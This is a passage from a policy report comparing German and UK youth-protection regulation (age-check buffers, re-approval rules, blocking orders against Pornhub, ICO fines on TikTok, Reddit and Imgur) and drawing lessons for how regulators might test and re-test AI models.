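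| True age | Passes at a threshold of 18 | Passes at a threshold of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.5% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 34% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 79% | 12% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 79% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.7% |

Because of the buffer, the system wrongly refuses about 88% of 20-year-olds at a threshold of 23. This is tolerable if they can show an identity document instead, because the mistake then delays them by only a few minutes. Without such an alternative, the website would shut out most of its youngest legal customers.

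These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the standard deviation is 3.5 years instead of 2.5, a 16-year-old's chance of passing at a threshold of 23 rises roughly ninefold, from about 0.3% to 2.3%. At a threshold of 18 it rises by only about a third, from 21% to 28%. With a large buffer, a 16-year-old passes only if the software makes a rare, extreme error, and a moderate loss of accuracy makes such errors much more common. Real errors may also not follow a bell curve. If the software consistently overestimates the age of one group of teenagers, they will pass more often than the table shows, and may pass every time they try.

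Safety buffers would be useful for AI models too. If a developer must add protections once a model can give serious help with a cyberattack, an examiner could require them somewhat earlier, in case the test has underestimated the model. Age buffers are easier to set, because examiners can test the software on thousands of people whose birthdays they know. Nobody has a comparable record of what AI models can really do. Examiners can learn something by seeing how much better a model performs with more attempts, better tools or further training, but they will still have to rely partly on judgement to set the buffer.

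### Which approvals survive an update

An approval remains informative as long as the things it depended on stay the same. These can include features of the product, the habits of its users and the tricks that outsiders know.

| What examiners approved | What can make the approval outdated | Rule on checking again |
|---|---|---|
| Game on disc | Add-ons, new online functions, hidden content that comes to light | The USK can rate add-ons; older ratings remain valid |
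| Questionnaire-based app rating | Any change that would alter an answer | The KJM reviews the rating system at least every three years |
| Filter | New software versions, children's move to other devices | The self-regulatory body reviews it at least every three years |
| Identity-based age check | Better forgeries, new ways to share access | The treaty sets no fixed interval |
| Face-based age estimate | A new model, a different mix of users | The treaty sets no fixed interval |

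A game rating is the approval most likely to stay accurate, because the game on the disc does not change. The USK can also review product extensions separately, so a new set of missions does not have to rely on the old rating. Usage risks are less stable. An update that adds open chat to the farming game would leave the rest of the game unchanged but could make the original notice badly incomplete. Games that publishers submitted before 2023 do not need notices about usage risks unless the USK reviews them again.

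The identity check is also fairly robust, because it relies on a document that the website's software does not produce. A face-based age estimate is the most fragile check, because the company can replace the model overnight without visibly changing the website. A new model that is more accurate on average could still be less accurate for 16-year-olds, so an examiner would have to measure its errors again before keeping the same buffer.

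JusProg's original approval would have gone out of date even if its code had never changed, because children were moving from PCs to phones. The three-year review can catch this, but much can change online in that time. The KJM has only three months to correct an examiners' mistake by voiding the approval of a filter or age check, and it can do so only if the self-regulatory body overstepped its margin of discretion. The Hot Coffee modification appeared about eight months after the game, when such a deadline would have passed.

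### A re-test trigger for AI models

An AI model may need new tests after an update, after a change in how people use it, or after someone finds a way around its safeguards. Retesting at fixed intervals would be too slow for some of these changes and wasteful for others. Fixed intervals can serve as a backstop, but an approval also needs to specify which events require a new test.

If updates are to trigger a new examination, the examiner needs a reliable way to identify the tested version. The FSM's later approval of JusProg specified version 2.2 for iOS, 1.0.1 for Android and 8.3.0 for Windows. A chatbot's public name is much less precise, because its developer can change the weights, the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the tools the model can use without changing the name. The approval record should list each of these components, and the developer should have to report changes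 to them. The examiner also needs a way to check the reports, such as a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which changes whenever the files do.

Requiring a full test after every change would give developers a reason to postpone even security fixes. The examiner could instead run a shorter comparison test after each update and repeat the full examination if the results got worse. If the old version gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations and the new one in 2%, even the shorter test needs about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten minutes per conversation, a human tester would need more than 380 hours for each version. The comparison therefore has to be automated, and the examiner needs the developer's permission to send a large number of requests and continued access to the old version.

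Some changes should lead to a full test without waiting for a comparison. A chatbot that gains memory, permission to spend money or a version for teenagers presents risks that the old test questions did not cover. Releasing a model's weights should also lead to a full test, because outsiders can then remove the model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

Events outside the company need a separate trigger for review, because the developer may have no changes to report. If researchers publish a new method for getting past the safeguards, or complaints show that children use a homework assistant as a companion, the regulator should be able to reopen the approval at any time without having to prove that the original examiners made a mistake. The KJM had to prove this in the JusProg case and lost in the interim proceedings, even though the gap in protection was real.

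## German enforcement against foreign platforms, 2019–2026

Most websites and apps never go through an approval procedure like those for games and filters, so the authorities have to find violations after the fact and persuade or force someone to end them. In Germany this works well for individual pieces of illegal content, even when the host is abroad. It has worked badly against foreign services that are legal for adults but accessible to children. The clearest example is a dispute that began in 2019 over pornography platforms and was still in the courts in October 2026.

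### What a 96% removal rate measures

jugendschutz.net recorded 15,099 violations in 2025, according to its annual report *Jugendschutz im Internet* (2026), edited by Steffen Eisentraut and Murat Özkilic. In 6,998 cases it notified the provider or a self-regulatory body and demanded removal. In 5,465, mostly sexual images of minors with a suspected link to Germany, it went straight to the law enforcement authorities, and it passed 2,071 to partner hotlines in other countries. It got the material removed in 96% of all cases. Only 76 cases, about one in 200, went to the KJM or the state media authorities for possible proceedings, and most of those concerned banned symbols such as the swastika.

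The overall removal rate of 96% is a success for abuse images. Sexualised violence made up 93% of the cases, and child abuse images alone made up 82%. A hosting company has no legitimate reason to keep such an image, risks prosecution if it does, and can end the violation by deleting a file. jugendschutz.net put only 576 cases in the less serious classes, such as pornography without an age barrier. Even if providers had ignored all 576, the overall rate could still have been 96%.

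Some design risks cannot be fixed by deleting content and would not lower the removal rate. Snapchat's Spotlight shows short public videos, and its German terms allow only users aged 16 and over to post or comment. Because there is no effective age check, young children post clips of themselves dancing or doing gymnastics, strangers leave sexual comments, and the algorithm then recommends similar clips. A moderator can remove each comment without changing any of this. YouTube's terms likewise reserve paid extras in livestreams for adults, but an account with a registered age of 16 can buy them.

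jugendschutz.net also tests how platforms treat ordinary users. It first reports illegal posts from an account that does not reveal who is behind it. If a post is still online after seven days, the centre writes to the platform under its own name and checks again a week later. In 2025 it did this with extremist posts on four services, most of them showing banned symbols, which are fairly easy to recognise.

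| Service | Posts reported | Gone after the anonymous report | Gone after the official letter as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 46 | 26% | 85% |
| TikTok | 136 | 29% | 100% |
| YouTube | 66 | 2% | 99% |
| Discord | 80 | 5% | 84% |

YouTube removed almost everything that the authority reported but almost nothing that an ordinary user reported. A regulator that looked only at the replies to its own letters would conclude that YouTube had an excellent reporting system. A chatbot developer could likewise fix the problems in every transcript a regulator sends while ignoring similar complaints from customers. Examiners therefore need to make some of their complaints anonymously.

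### KIVI and the cases it produces

The state media authorities look for violations themselves, using an AI search tool called KIVI. Tobias Schmid, who directs the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, described the procedure to the state parliament in June 2026 in *Stellungnahme Anhörung Landtag NRW* (Schmid, 2026). Staff use KIVI to help find content that may be illegal and send it to a central reporting office at the Federal Criminal Police, which secures the evidence, considers a prosecution and then suggests that the media authority have the content removed. The authority checks the case under media law and, if it finds a violation, sends the platform an order. Every quarter, the authorities also forward their orders against very large platforms to the European Commission, which can look for a wider problem behind the individual posts.

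The KJM decided 553 online cases in the two years to February 2025, nearly six times as many as in the previous two. It credits the increase to the KIVI tool, cooperation with the police and better coordination. When Schmid spoke, the states were planning a treaty amendment to give such tools an explicit legal basis. He called the amendment a clarification, so he evidently considered their use lawful already.

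KIVI has also influenced which violations reach the KJM. Most of the public's complaints about online services in those two years concerned pornography, but of the violations the KJM established, 218 were incitement to hatred, 125 were Holocaust denial and only two were ordinary pornography. One likely reason is that an authority can quickly pursue a hateful post that software finds on a public profile, whereas a complaint about a pornography site often involves a company in another country.

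A search tool of this kind would be much less useful for chatbots. It can scan public posts, but a teenager's conversation with a companion chatbot appears only on the teenager's screen and in the company's records. Examiners have to talk to the chatbot themselves or obtain the company's logs.

Even with more cases, formal sanctions remain rare. The BLM, Bavaria's media authority, lists six kinds of action in a chart in its March 2026 report. Taken in the order of the chart's labels, the figures are:

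| Action by the Bavarian authority | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports to platforms through their reporting systems | 1,967 |
| Proceedings against content providers under the states' treaty | 164 |
| Cases passed to prosecutors | 63 |
| Informal notices to providers | 15 |
| Procedures under Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act | 7 |
| Blocking orders to internet access providers | 4 |

This order fits the BLM's other figures. In 2025 the BLM sent 51 suspected hate posts to a specialised prosecution office in Munich, which would account for most of the 63 referrals.

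The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets common EU rules for online platforms and has applied in full since February 2024. Article 9 covers orders to remove illegal content, which authorities can send to platforms in other countries. Germany's state media authorities issued 16 such orders in total in 2025, according to the *Activity report 2025* (2026) of the Digital Services Coordinator, the German office that coordinates DSA enforcement. The authorities first report the content to the platform, then hold a hearing, and issue an order only if the content is still there afterwards.

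A small number of orders does not necessarily mean weak enforcement, because platforms may comply without one if they expect to lose in court. According to Schmid, platforms mostly cooperate when content is illegal for adults as well as minors. But pornography sites have much more to lose from age checks than YouTube has from deleting a swastika, so the authorities could not rely on their cooperation.

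### Seven years of proceedings over Pornhub

German law lets websites show pornography only to adults, behind the two-step age check described earlier. Pornhub and similar sites were open to anyone. In 2019 the North Rhine-Westphalian authority opened proceedings against the three largest pornography platforms. In June 2020 it told two companies in Cyprus to protect minors on Pornhub, YouPorn and Mydirtyhobby. The companies refused to introduce the age checks and sued.

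The Düsseldorf Administrative Court ruled for the authority in the main proceedings in April 2023, nearly three years after the authority issued its orders. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that the formal complaint and the ban on distributing the sites without adequate age checks were lawful. But the authority still had no practical way to make a company in Cyprus comply.

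It therefore turned to companies within its reach, and in April 2024 it ordered two German internet access providers, Telekom and Vodafone, to block Pornhub and YouPorn. The media authority of Rhineland-Palatinate issued similar orders, including one to the provider 1&1. None of these providers had broken youth protection law, but they were the last point between the websites and German households where a German authority could intervene.

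The blocks in Rhineland-Palatinate used the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into the numerical address of a computer. When a customer enters a blocked name, the access provider's directory does not return the right address, but the website stays online. A customer can get around the block in a few minutes by choosing a different directory in the device's settings. The website's operator can get around it for everyone by offering the same content under a new name that the order does not list.

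Operators used copies of their sites under other domain names, known as mirror domains, to evade German blocking orders, according to the BLM. The amended treaty now makes it easier to block a copy with the same content. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *Websperren durch Landesmedienanstalten* that new orders against extremist and violent websites cover all the mirror pages known to the authorities. The authorities therefore don't need a new procedure for each known copy, but operators can still register domain names that the authorities haven't seen yet.

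The treaty also lets the authorities target a provider's income. Banks and card companies may not forward payments to providers that violate its rules on illegal or adults-only content. The BLM intends this payment ban mainly for especially serious cases, such as online shops that sell banned Nazi memorabilia. The ban would do less against a free video site funded by advertising.

### Why the blocks failed in court

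Aylo, the Cypriot company behind Pornhub and YouPorn, challenged the blocks in several German courts. The Berlin Administrative Court rejected its urgent applications in April 2025, and courts in Munich and Koblenz also sided with the authorities that summer. Then the Düsseldorf court, which had supported the North Rhine-Westphalian authority in 2023, suspended the blocking orders to Telekom and Vodafone.

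| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Düsseldorf Administrative Court | Orders against the platforms lawful |
| April 2025 | Berlin Administrative Court | Blocks stay for now |
| June 2025 | Munich Administrative Court | Block stays for now |
| July 2025 | Koblenz Higher Administrative Court | Blocks stay for now |
| November 2025 | Düsseldorf Administrative Court | Blocks suspended |
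| January 2026 | Neustadt Administrative Court | Blocks annulled |
| October 2026 | Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia | Providers still need not block |

For a while, whether a customer could open Pornhub or YouPorn depended on their internet provider. heise's *Telekom and Vodafone do not have to block Pornhub and YouPorn* reports that the Koblenz court had just kept both sites blocked for 1&1 customers when the Düsseldorf court ruled that Telekom and Vodafone did not have to block them.

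The Düsseldorf court suspended the orders because they might breach EU law (Schmitz-Berndt, 2026, *Provider of pornographic websites successful following an urgent appeal*). The law firm Noerr's *Striking a balance between the European country of origin principle* describes the decision as a marked change of course from the rulings in Munich and Koblenz. Under the country-of-origin principle, Cyprus is mainly responsible for supervising a company established there. EU law allows other states to make exceptions for individual services, including to protect minors, but they must normally first ask the home country to act.

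The Neustadt court went further, holding that the DSA had created a harmonised EU framework for protecting young people online and took precedence over the German treaty, according to White & Case's *German courts annul internet blocking orders against pornography platforms*. heise reports that the judges regarded the German blocks as inadmissible unilateral action. The country-of-origin principle concerns which state may act, while the DSA's precedence concerns which law applies, so a German authority could win on one point and still lose on the other.

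In June 2026, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice seemed to give national regulators more room to act. Two Czech companies, including the operator of XVideos, had challenged a French law that requires age checks on pornography sites. *Frankreich darf Pornoseiten zu Alterskontrollen zwingen* (Köver, 2026) reports that the court allowed France to impose this requirement under certain conditions, even on providers established elsewhere in the EU.

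After the judgment, the higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia decided on 9 October 2026 that internet providers still did not have to block the two sites, as NRW-Justiz's *Oberverwaltungsgericht NRW* (2026) announced. The court considered authorities elsewhere in the EU responsible, according to n-tv's *Beschluss* (2026). The decision is provisional, but by the time it was made, a child who was 11 when the authority opened its proceedings was an adult or about to become one, and Pornhub was still available without an adequate age check.

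There is a good argument for the country-of-origin principle. Without it, a small company with customers throughout the EU could face 27 different sets of rules, and a government that disliked a foreign newspaper could try to have it blocked in the name of protecting children. The argument is much weaker where the home country does not enforce an adequate standard. Cypriot authorities have little reason to spend their limited budget on protecting children in Germany, and German voters cannot hold them to account.

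Schmid wants to solve this by having the Commission deal with systemic risks on the largest platforms and letting each member state decide what counts as harmful to minors. This division would suit content on which national standards differ, such as depictions of violence. It would help less with addictive feeds or messages from strangers, since a platform usually has one design for all of Europe.

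### The European Commission takes over the largest platforms

The DSA gives the Commission sole responsibility for systemic risks on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In May 2025, the Commission opened proceedings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos over the protection of minors. Stripchat has since fallen below that threshold, so its case covers only the period before it did. The proceedings do not cover YouPorn, although it belongs to the same company as Pornhub.

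In March 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that all four platforms had broken the DSA. Schmid complains that this took almost a year, but his own authority took six to 18 months from opening its proceedings in 2019 to issuing its orders, so the Commission was not slow by comparison. The Commission's great advantage over his authority is that it cannot be required to leave the matter to Cyprus.

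The Commission is also examining how platforms work, which removal statistics do not capture. Schmid lists proceedings against Snap, a preliminary finding on TikTok's addictive design and another on inadequate age checks at Instagram and Facebook. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that case concerned a misleading verification badge, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, not the protection of minors.

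Schmid sees a gap in the sanctions too. Apart from fines, the DSA does not specify what happens to a platform that keeps neglecting its duties, and the Commission largely decides for itself whether to impose interim measures. He proposes a fixed escalation. If a platform made no significant improvement within, say, a year, it would have to introduce an age restriction throughout the EU. This would make the consequences of delay predictable, unlike a fine whose size and date are unknown.

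### The BzKJ and the duty to take precautions

Since 2021, federal law has required platforms to take precautions to protect minors. This duty covers platform design features that a search for illegal posts would miss. The BzKJ, the federal agency that supervises compliance, prefers dialogue to fines.

The agency had hardly begun this work when EU law narrowed its role. Its unit for children's rights in digital services now enforces the DSA's rules on minors, but only against providers based in Germany or with their legal representative there. In 2025 jugendschutz.net examined the precautions of TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Spotify, none of which has its European headquarters in Germany. The Digital Services Coordinator also had to forward 255 complaints to other EU countries that year, 237 of them to Ireland, where many large American technology companies have their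 European subsidiaries.

The unit had eight employees in 2025 and a budget allocation of €100,000. The Digital Services Coordinator's report gives these figures for its cases:

| Step | Precautions for minors | Terms that children can understand |
|---|---|---|
| Services viewed and evaluated | 31 | 39 |
| Providers asked for their views | 12 | 5 |
| Dialogues with providers | 8 | 5 |
| Improvements after dialogue | 0 | 0 |
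| Orders | 0 | 0 |
| Procedures discontinued | 7 | 17 |

The report's table lists eight dialogues on precautions, but its text says the dialogue with providers has yet to happen. The unit had issued no orders, and the report records no improvement that followed a dialogue.

One year is too short a period to conclude that dialogue does not work. The Commission published its guidelines on protecting minors only in July 2025, and the unit then had to assess services against them. The Digital Services Coordinator has had some success with a similar approach. It opened 30 procedures in 2024 and 2025, and ten ended without an order or fine because the providers promptly fixed the problem. However, its cases often concern formal duties, such as providing a complaint form, which cost a company much less to meet than changing a feature that keeps teenagers online.

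Dialogue is also more persuasive when backed by a credible penalty. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a large company's annual worldwide turnover for serious violations, but a company that has never seen the agency issue an order can easily keep talking for a year.

The BzKJ has also pointed out that services change too quickly for it to declare any of them permanently compliant. A platform can have exemplary settings in March and introduce a public map of its users' locations in April. Discontinuing a procedure therefore doesn't certify that a service will stay compliant, and a small unit has to keep re-examining services.

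### Which obstacles apply to AI developers

The German cases failed or stalled because of evasion, delay, too few staff and the difficulty of enforcing the law across borders. Some of these problems would affect an AI developer in the United States or China much more than others.

Germany's legal power over a foreign developer is most limited when the developer has a subsidiary in another EU country. If Germany tried to impose its own age checks on a chatbot that an American company runs through Ireland, the company could make the same arguments as Aylo. The country-of-origin principle does not protect a company with no establishment in the EU. In December 2024 the KJM decided to have several telecommunications companies block the Arabic and English websites of Al-Manar TV, a Lebanese station run by Hezbollah. No other member state was responsible for the sites. Germany would thus have more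 legal freedom to act against a Chinese developer without a European office, but it would find it harder to collect a fine.

For general-purpose AI models, EU law reduces the conflict between member states by giving the Commission the power to examine these models. The Commission still depends on the developer's interest in the European market. A company that earns much of its revenue in Europe will probably let examiners in, but one that earns little there can withdraw its product, which also ends the examiners' access.

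Withdrawing a website from Germany or blocking it there would protect German children, because they could no longer open it. Neither step would be enough against the most serious AI risks. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, blocking it in Germany does not protect German hospitals from an attacker in another country. To reduce such risks, a regulator has to influence what the developer releases anywhere, which none of the German powers can do.

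The developer of a well-known chatbot is less likely to evade enforcement by changing web addresses, because it would lose much of the value of its paying customers, business contracts and brand. Payment restrictions would also work better against a subscription service than against a free pornography site. The operator of a small companion app, however, can close it and open another under a new name with the same underlying model.

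Enforcement is harder still against models with published weights. A mirror domain usually belongs to the operator of the original site, so an order against that operator at least applies to the person who controls the mirror. An order against the developer of a published model would not stop the thousands of unrelated people who may be running copies. Developers in both the United States and China publish weights.

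The shortage of staff would affect AI oversight wherever the developer is based. Doing the comparison test from the section on approvals by hand would take about 770 hours for both versions of a model. Eight people who each work 1,600 hours a year could complete about 16 of these tests a year if they did nothing else, and each test would cover a single question. Automation can remove much of this work, as KIVI did for finding illegal posts, but people still have to judge the results, hear the company and defend the decision in court. A regulator that buys testing software therefore also needs more lawyers and examiners.

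Delay is probably the most serious of these problems for AI. Pornhub was essentially the same kind of website in 2026 as in 2019, so a judgment on the old facts was still useful. A chatbot, however, may run on several different models in a year. The developer could withdraw one version before a court ruled on it, then argue that the decision did not apply to its successor.

Faster courts would help, but lawmakers can also change who benefits from delay. At present a service usually stays open while the authority proves its case. Schmid cites a Canadian bill that would reverse this for social media and AI services by imposing an age restriction unless they could credibly show that they met their duties to protect young people. Companies would then have a strong reason to provide evidence quickly, because they would lose young users during any delay. The regulator would still need the expertise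 to judge the evidence, and small developers would find it harder to afford the proof.

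## The UK children's code, 2018–2026

The children's code uses data protection law to regulate the design of online services. This works because many features that worry parents depend on personal data. An endless feed requires a record of what a teenager has already watched, and friend suggestions require data on who follows whom. A company that must justify using this data must therefore justify the feature too.

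In its submission *ICO's Children's Code Strategy 2024-25* (2024), the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigned for the code, gives the example of an app that suggests a child to a stranger as a friend because both follow the same pop star. Under the code, the company needs to explain why using the child's taste in music this way is good for the child.

The ICO also avoided the kind of dispute that German authorities had over Cyprus, because data protection law applies to any company that offers services to people in the UK, wherever the company is. MediaLab, the Californian owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, had no UK office or employees when it received the ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc. under Section 155(1) Data Protection Act 2018* (2026).

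### A code that counts as evidence

The legal basis for the children's code is the Data Protection Act 2018, which followed a December 2017 parliamentary debate led by Baroness Kidron, the founder of 5Rights. A first draft of the code went out for consultation in April 2019, and services had until 2 September 2021 to conform to the final version.

The ICO cannot fine a company for breaking the code, but it can fine one for breaking the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the 2018 Act requires the ICO to take the code into account when it judges whether a service has broken the UK GDPR.

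An app that made a 14-year-old's profile public by default would depart from the code's standard on default settings. The ICO would still have to show that the app had broken data protection law, for example by using the child's data unfairly or failing to build in privacy by default. The code would be evidence of what the law expects, but the company could answer that it had protected the child in some other way. This lets companies use better protections than the ICO's, but it adds a legal argument to every case.

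### What the 15 standards require

The standards fall into four rough groups:

| Purpose | Standards |
|---|---|
| Considering children before launch | Best interests of the child, impact assessments, age-appropriate application |
| Limiting the use of data | Harmful uses, default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, location, profiling, nudges |
| Information, promises and control | Transparency, keeping to published policies, parental controls, tools for exercising data rights |
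| Devices | Connected toys and other devices |

The best interests standard comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A company must consider children's safety and health, but also their freedom of expression and ability to form their own views, so banning children from all its services would not satisfy the standard. The company may still make money, but under the code its commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

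In an impact assessment, a company describes what it plans to do with data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. The law requires one before any use of data that is likely to put people at high risk, and the ICO's list of such uses includes offering online services directly to children.

Children's settings must protect their privacy by default, unless the company has a compelling reason not to. Location sharing must be off by default, and if a child lets friends see where they are, the sharing must stop when the session ends. Profiling, which means predicting a person's interests or behaviour from their data, must also be off by default unless there is a compelling reason. A service that profiles children must protect them from harmful effects, such as a feed that keeps recommending extreme diets.

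The code's standard on nudges forbids designs that push children to weaken their privacy or hand over data the service does not need. Without this standard, a service could get around the code's other protections. For example, an app might start with location sharing off, then show a large bright "Share" button every morning next to a small grey "Not now". After a week, many children will have pressed "Share".

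A tester can easily check most of these settings from a new account, but two people could look at the same feed and disagree about whether it serves a child's best interests.

### The ICO's powers and a weak point in them

The ICO has powers at all three levels of access. Its staff can open an account like anyone else. They can use an information notice to demand documents and answers. An assessment notice lets them enter a company's premises, inspect its equipment and watch how it handles data. The ICO can then order a company to change its practices or stop using the data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also provides for compulsory interviews and technical reports. Unlike Ofcom, the ICO cannot seek a court order to block a service.

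These legal powers are strong, but a company can delay their use by appealing. In February 2025 the ICO opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos, and sent it an information notice, which TikTok appealed. According to the ICO's *Children’s Code Strategy progress update* (2025), TikTok did not have to hand over the information while the appeal was pending, and the appeal was still pending that December.

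This delay was particularly unfortunate because recommendation systems are hard to examine from outside. Every account gets a different feed, so the ICO could have learned far more from the company's records than from a few test accounts. A regulator of AI models would face the same problem if a developer could withhold its internal test results by appealing. A law could avoid this by requiring the developer to deposit the documents with the court at once, so that the regulator could read them as soon as it won the appeal.

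### Checking sign-ups and settings

By the time the ICO launched its children's code strategy in April 2024, it had audited 11 organisations and assessed another 44 against the code, according to its *Protecting children's privacy online*. The strategy focused on social media and video platforms, and on four topics: privacy and location settings, targeted advertising, recommendation systems, and the data of children under 13.

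The method was simple. Staff looked at what a young person encounters when signing up and at the settings that a new account starts with. They then asked companies to explain or change what they had found, and followed up to see whether the changes had come. The ICO assessed 32 platforms and had questions about the privacy settings of 12. By December 2025 it reported these outcomes:

| Outcome | Platforms |
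|---|---|
| Showed the ICO that they had good practice | Soda, Vimeo, Wizz |
| Made the changes the ICO wanted | Dailymotion, Hoop, Twitch, Viber |
| Made some of the changes | Vero, WeAre8 |
| Changed their terms to admit only adults | BeFriend, Flickr |
| Unavailable in the UK | Triller |

This is a better record than the BzKJ's small unit has, which reported no improvements after dialogue in 2025. Requests for specific changes to settings seem to work well when the changes are cheap.

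BeFriend and Flickr are harder to count as successes. If a platform changes its terms to "18 and over" but only asks users for their date of birth, some children will stay by lying about it and will then get an adult's settings. Under its guidance, however, the ICO may respond to a complaint by looking for evidence that the company applies its age limit in practice.

### Who counted the improvements

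In a progress update, the ICO credits its strategy with positive changes at 11 platforms, but gives the number of children who benefited as both "over three million" and "at least one million". The ICO's *Improving online privacy for up to 11.7 million children* (2026) has a much larger number in its title, equal to about 98% of British children aged three to 17, the share with internet access at home. This is the number of children the work could reach, and nobody has measured an improvement for each of them.

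The changes themselves are easier to verify. X stopped showing advertisements to under-18s and no longer lets them turn on location sharing in posts, and Viber switched off personalised advertising for children. Even before the code applied in full, Facebook and Instagram had stopped using data other than age and location to target advertisements at under-18s, and YouTube had turned off autoplay for them by default.

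In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, counted 128 such changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, with a peak of 42 in 2021. The peak fits the theory that the code's deadline had an effect, since the ICO had not yet fined anyone over children's data on a social media platform. But the study is only partly independent, because Wood had worked on the code at the ICO, and 5Rights and the London School of Economics jointly run the research centre that published it. Other laws and public pressure were also pushing companies to act in those years.

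A count of changes gives minor changes the same weight as major ones. A new parental control adds one to the total even if hardly any parents use it. The 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of the Children's Code* reports that Wood also found some companies moving from built-in protection to tools that parents or children have to switch on themselves.

In 2025 an international group of privacy regulators tested almost 900 websites and apps used by children. Addleshaw Goddard reports that they got past the age checks on 72% of those they reviewed, most often where the service only asked users their age. This was not a test of the British code, because the sites came from many countries and there was no earlier measurement to compare. But the results suggest that the number of platforms with an age check would be a poor measure of how many children the checks keep out.

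### Three fines and the years they took

The ICO has fined three platforms over children's data:

| Platform | Period of the conduct | Fine | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | May 2018 to July 2020 | £12.7 million, April 2023 | Appealed; dropped the appeal in September 2026 |
| Imgur | September 2021 to September 2025 | £247,590, February 2026 | MediaLab had accepted the main finding in principle |
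| Reddit | May 2018 to July 2025 | £14.47 million, February 2026 | Appealed; dropped the appeal in December 2026 |

TikTok asked new users for their date of birth and turned away those who gave an age under 13, but many children lied. *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026) puts the number of affected under-13s at over 1.4 million, while *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (The News International, 2026) gives the regulator's estimate as around 1.75 million. All of the conduct took place before the code came into force, so the £12.7m fine was based on general data protection law.

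TikTok's appeal ended before a tribunal had considered whether it broke that law. The ICO needs a court's permission to fine a company for using data for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes, and TikTok argued that its purpose was artistic because its algorithm promoted videos that people had made with its creative tools. The First-tier Tribunal rejected this argument in June 2025, as did the Upper Tribunal in August 2026. The judges found that the algorithm was "unaware of, and indifferent to" whether a video was art, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Creative differences*. In *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026), the Upper Tribunal judges also regretted that a fine from 2023 had reached them only in 2026, and only on a preliminary point. TikTok dropped the appeal in September 2026, more than six years after the conduct had ended.

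Reddit did even less to keep young children out. Its terms excluded under-13s, but it had no system for checking anyone's age until July 2025. It also did not assess the risks to children before January 2025, although its terms allowed 13- to 17-year-olds. According to Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement*, Reddit argued that under-13s made up only about 1% of its users and that it had not designed the platform to appeal to children. The ICO replied that 1% of such a large platform was still a substantial number of children.

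Reddit's own age limit weakened its case. A company needs a legal basis for using someone's data. Reddit could not rely on consent for children under 13 because their parents had to give or authorise it, and Reddit had not asked them. It could not rely on a contract because its terms excluded these children. It also could not claim a legitimate interest in using their data to provide a service that it said was not for them. A company that sets an age limit but does not enforce it can therefore end up without a legal basis for using the data of the children who get in.

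The ICO reduced the fine from £17.6 million after hearing Reddit's arguments, according to MLex's *Reddit's £14.5m UK privacy fine was cut by almost a fifth* (2026). Reddit appealed in April 2026. It withdrew the appeal on 4 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner’s Office investigation into Reddit over use of children’s data*. In Smalley's *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine* (2026), the company said it still disagreed with the decision. Because both large companies gave up, no tribunal has fully tested the ICO's view of unenforced age limits.

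Imgur had no age check, and its terms allowed under-13s to use it if a parent supervised them. When the ICO asked how many underage accounts Imgur's owner, MediaLab, had removed in the past year, MediaLab answered "None". It could not say how many children used the site, so the ICO's economists multiplied survey results by population figures. For example, about 2% of 12-year-olds used Imgur in 2023, or roughly 16,800 children. Their estimates for all under-13s ranged from 46,000 to 96,000 a year. Most of the survey figures were whole percentages, so "1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to almost 1.5%. The estimates are precise enough to show that many children used the site, but not whether a new age check had reduced their number by a third.

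ICO staff also tested Imgur in April and July 2025, on an iPhone or iPad and on an Android device, in the app and in a browser, with and without an account. They found violent and sexual images and material about eating disorders. Some potentially harmful content was available even with the "mature content" setting switched off. These findings made the case more serious, but the violations were the missing parental consent and risk assessment.

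The ICO identified social media as a high-risk sector in May 2021 but did not write to MediaLab about Imgur's lack of age checks until August 2024. In September 2025, about three weeks after the ICO told it of a planned £393,000 fine, MediaLab blocked British users. The ICO later cut the fine by 37%. Most of the time between May 2021 and the fine passed before the investigation began, and faster courts would not have shortened that period.

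### 5Rights' complaint about enforcement

In October 2024, 5Rights complained that the ICO had not issued a single fine for breaches of the code. It also objected that the ICO had contacted 11 services without naming them, and had not turned the changes it obtained into clear expectations for other services. 5Rights criticised the strategy's focus on social media and video, because games and schools' software can also carry serious risks. It called for an independent review of the ICO.

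The ICO responds that it starts with the services that pose the greatest risks, explains the law to them and uses its formal powers if they do not comply. It has since addressed some of the criticism. Its December 2025 progress update names platforms and describes what they changed, and it has begun to monitor ten popular mobile games. It is also checking 17 platforms that appear to rely mainly on users to state their own age. In March 2026 it published an open letter telling platforms with a minimum age to use a better method than self-declaration.

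5Rights is right that enforcement has been slow. The first fines for conduct covered by the code came nearly four and a half years after it fully applied. The ICO is also right that a fine is a poor measure of success if a company will change a setting when asked, and asking is much faster. But there is still no public record of the ICO's tests. If the ICO published which accounts it had opened, on what date and with what settings, journalists and parents could repeat the tests after the next update. In 2026, 5Rights welcomed the fines but called on the ICO to say what companies had to change and whether they had done it. 5Rights also wants Parliament to put the code into primary legislation.

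### California's copy and the free-speech objection

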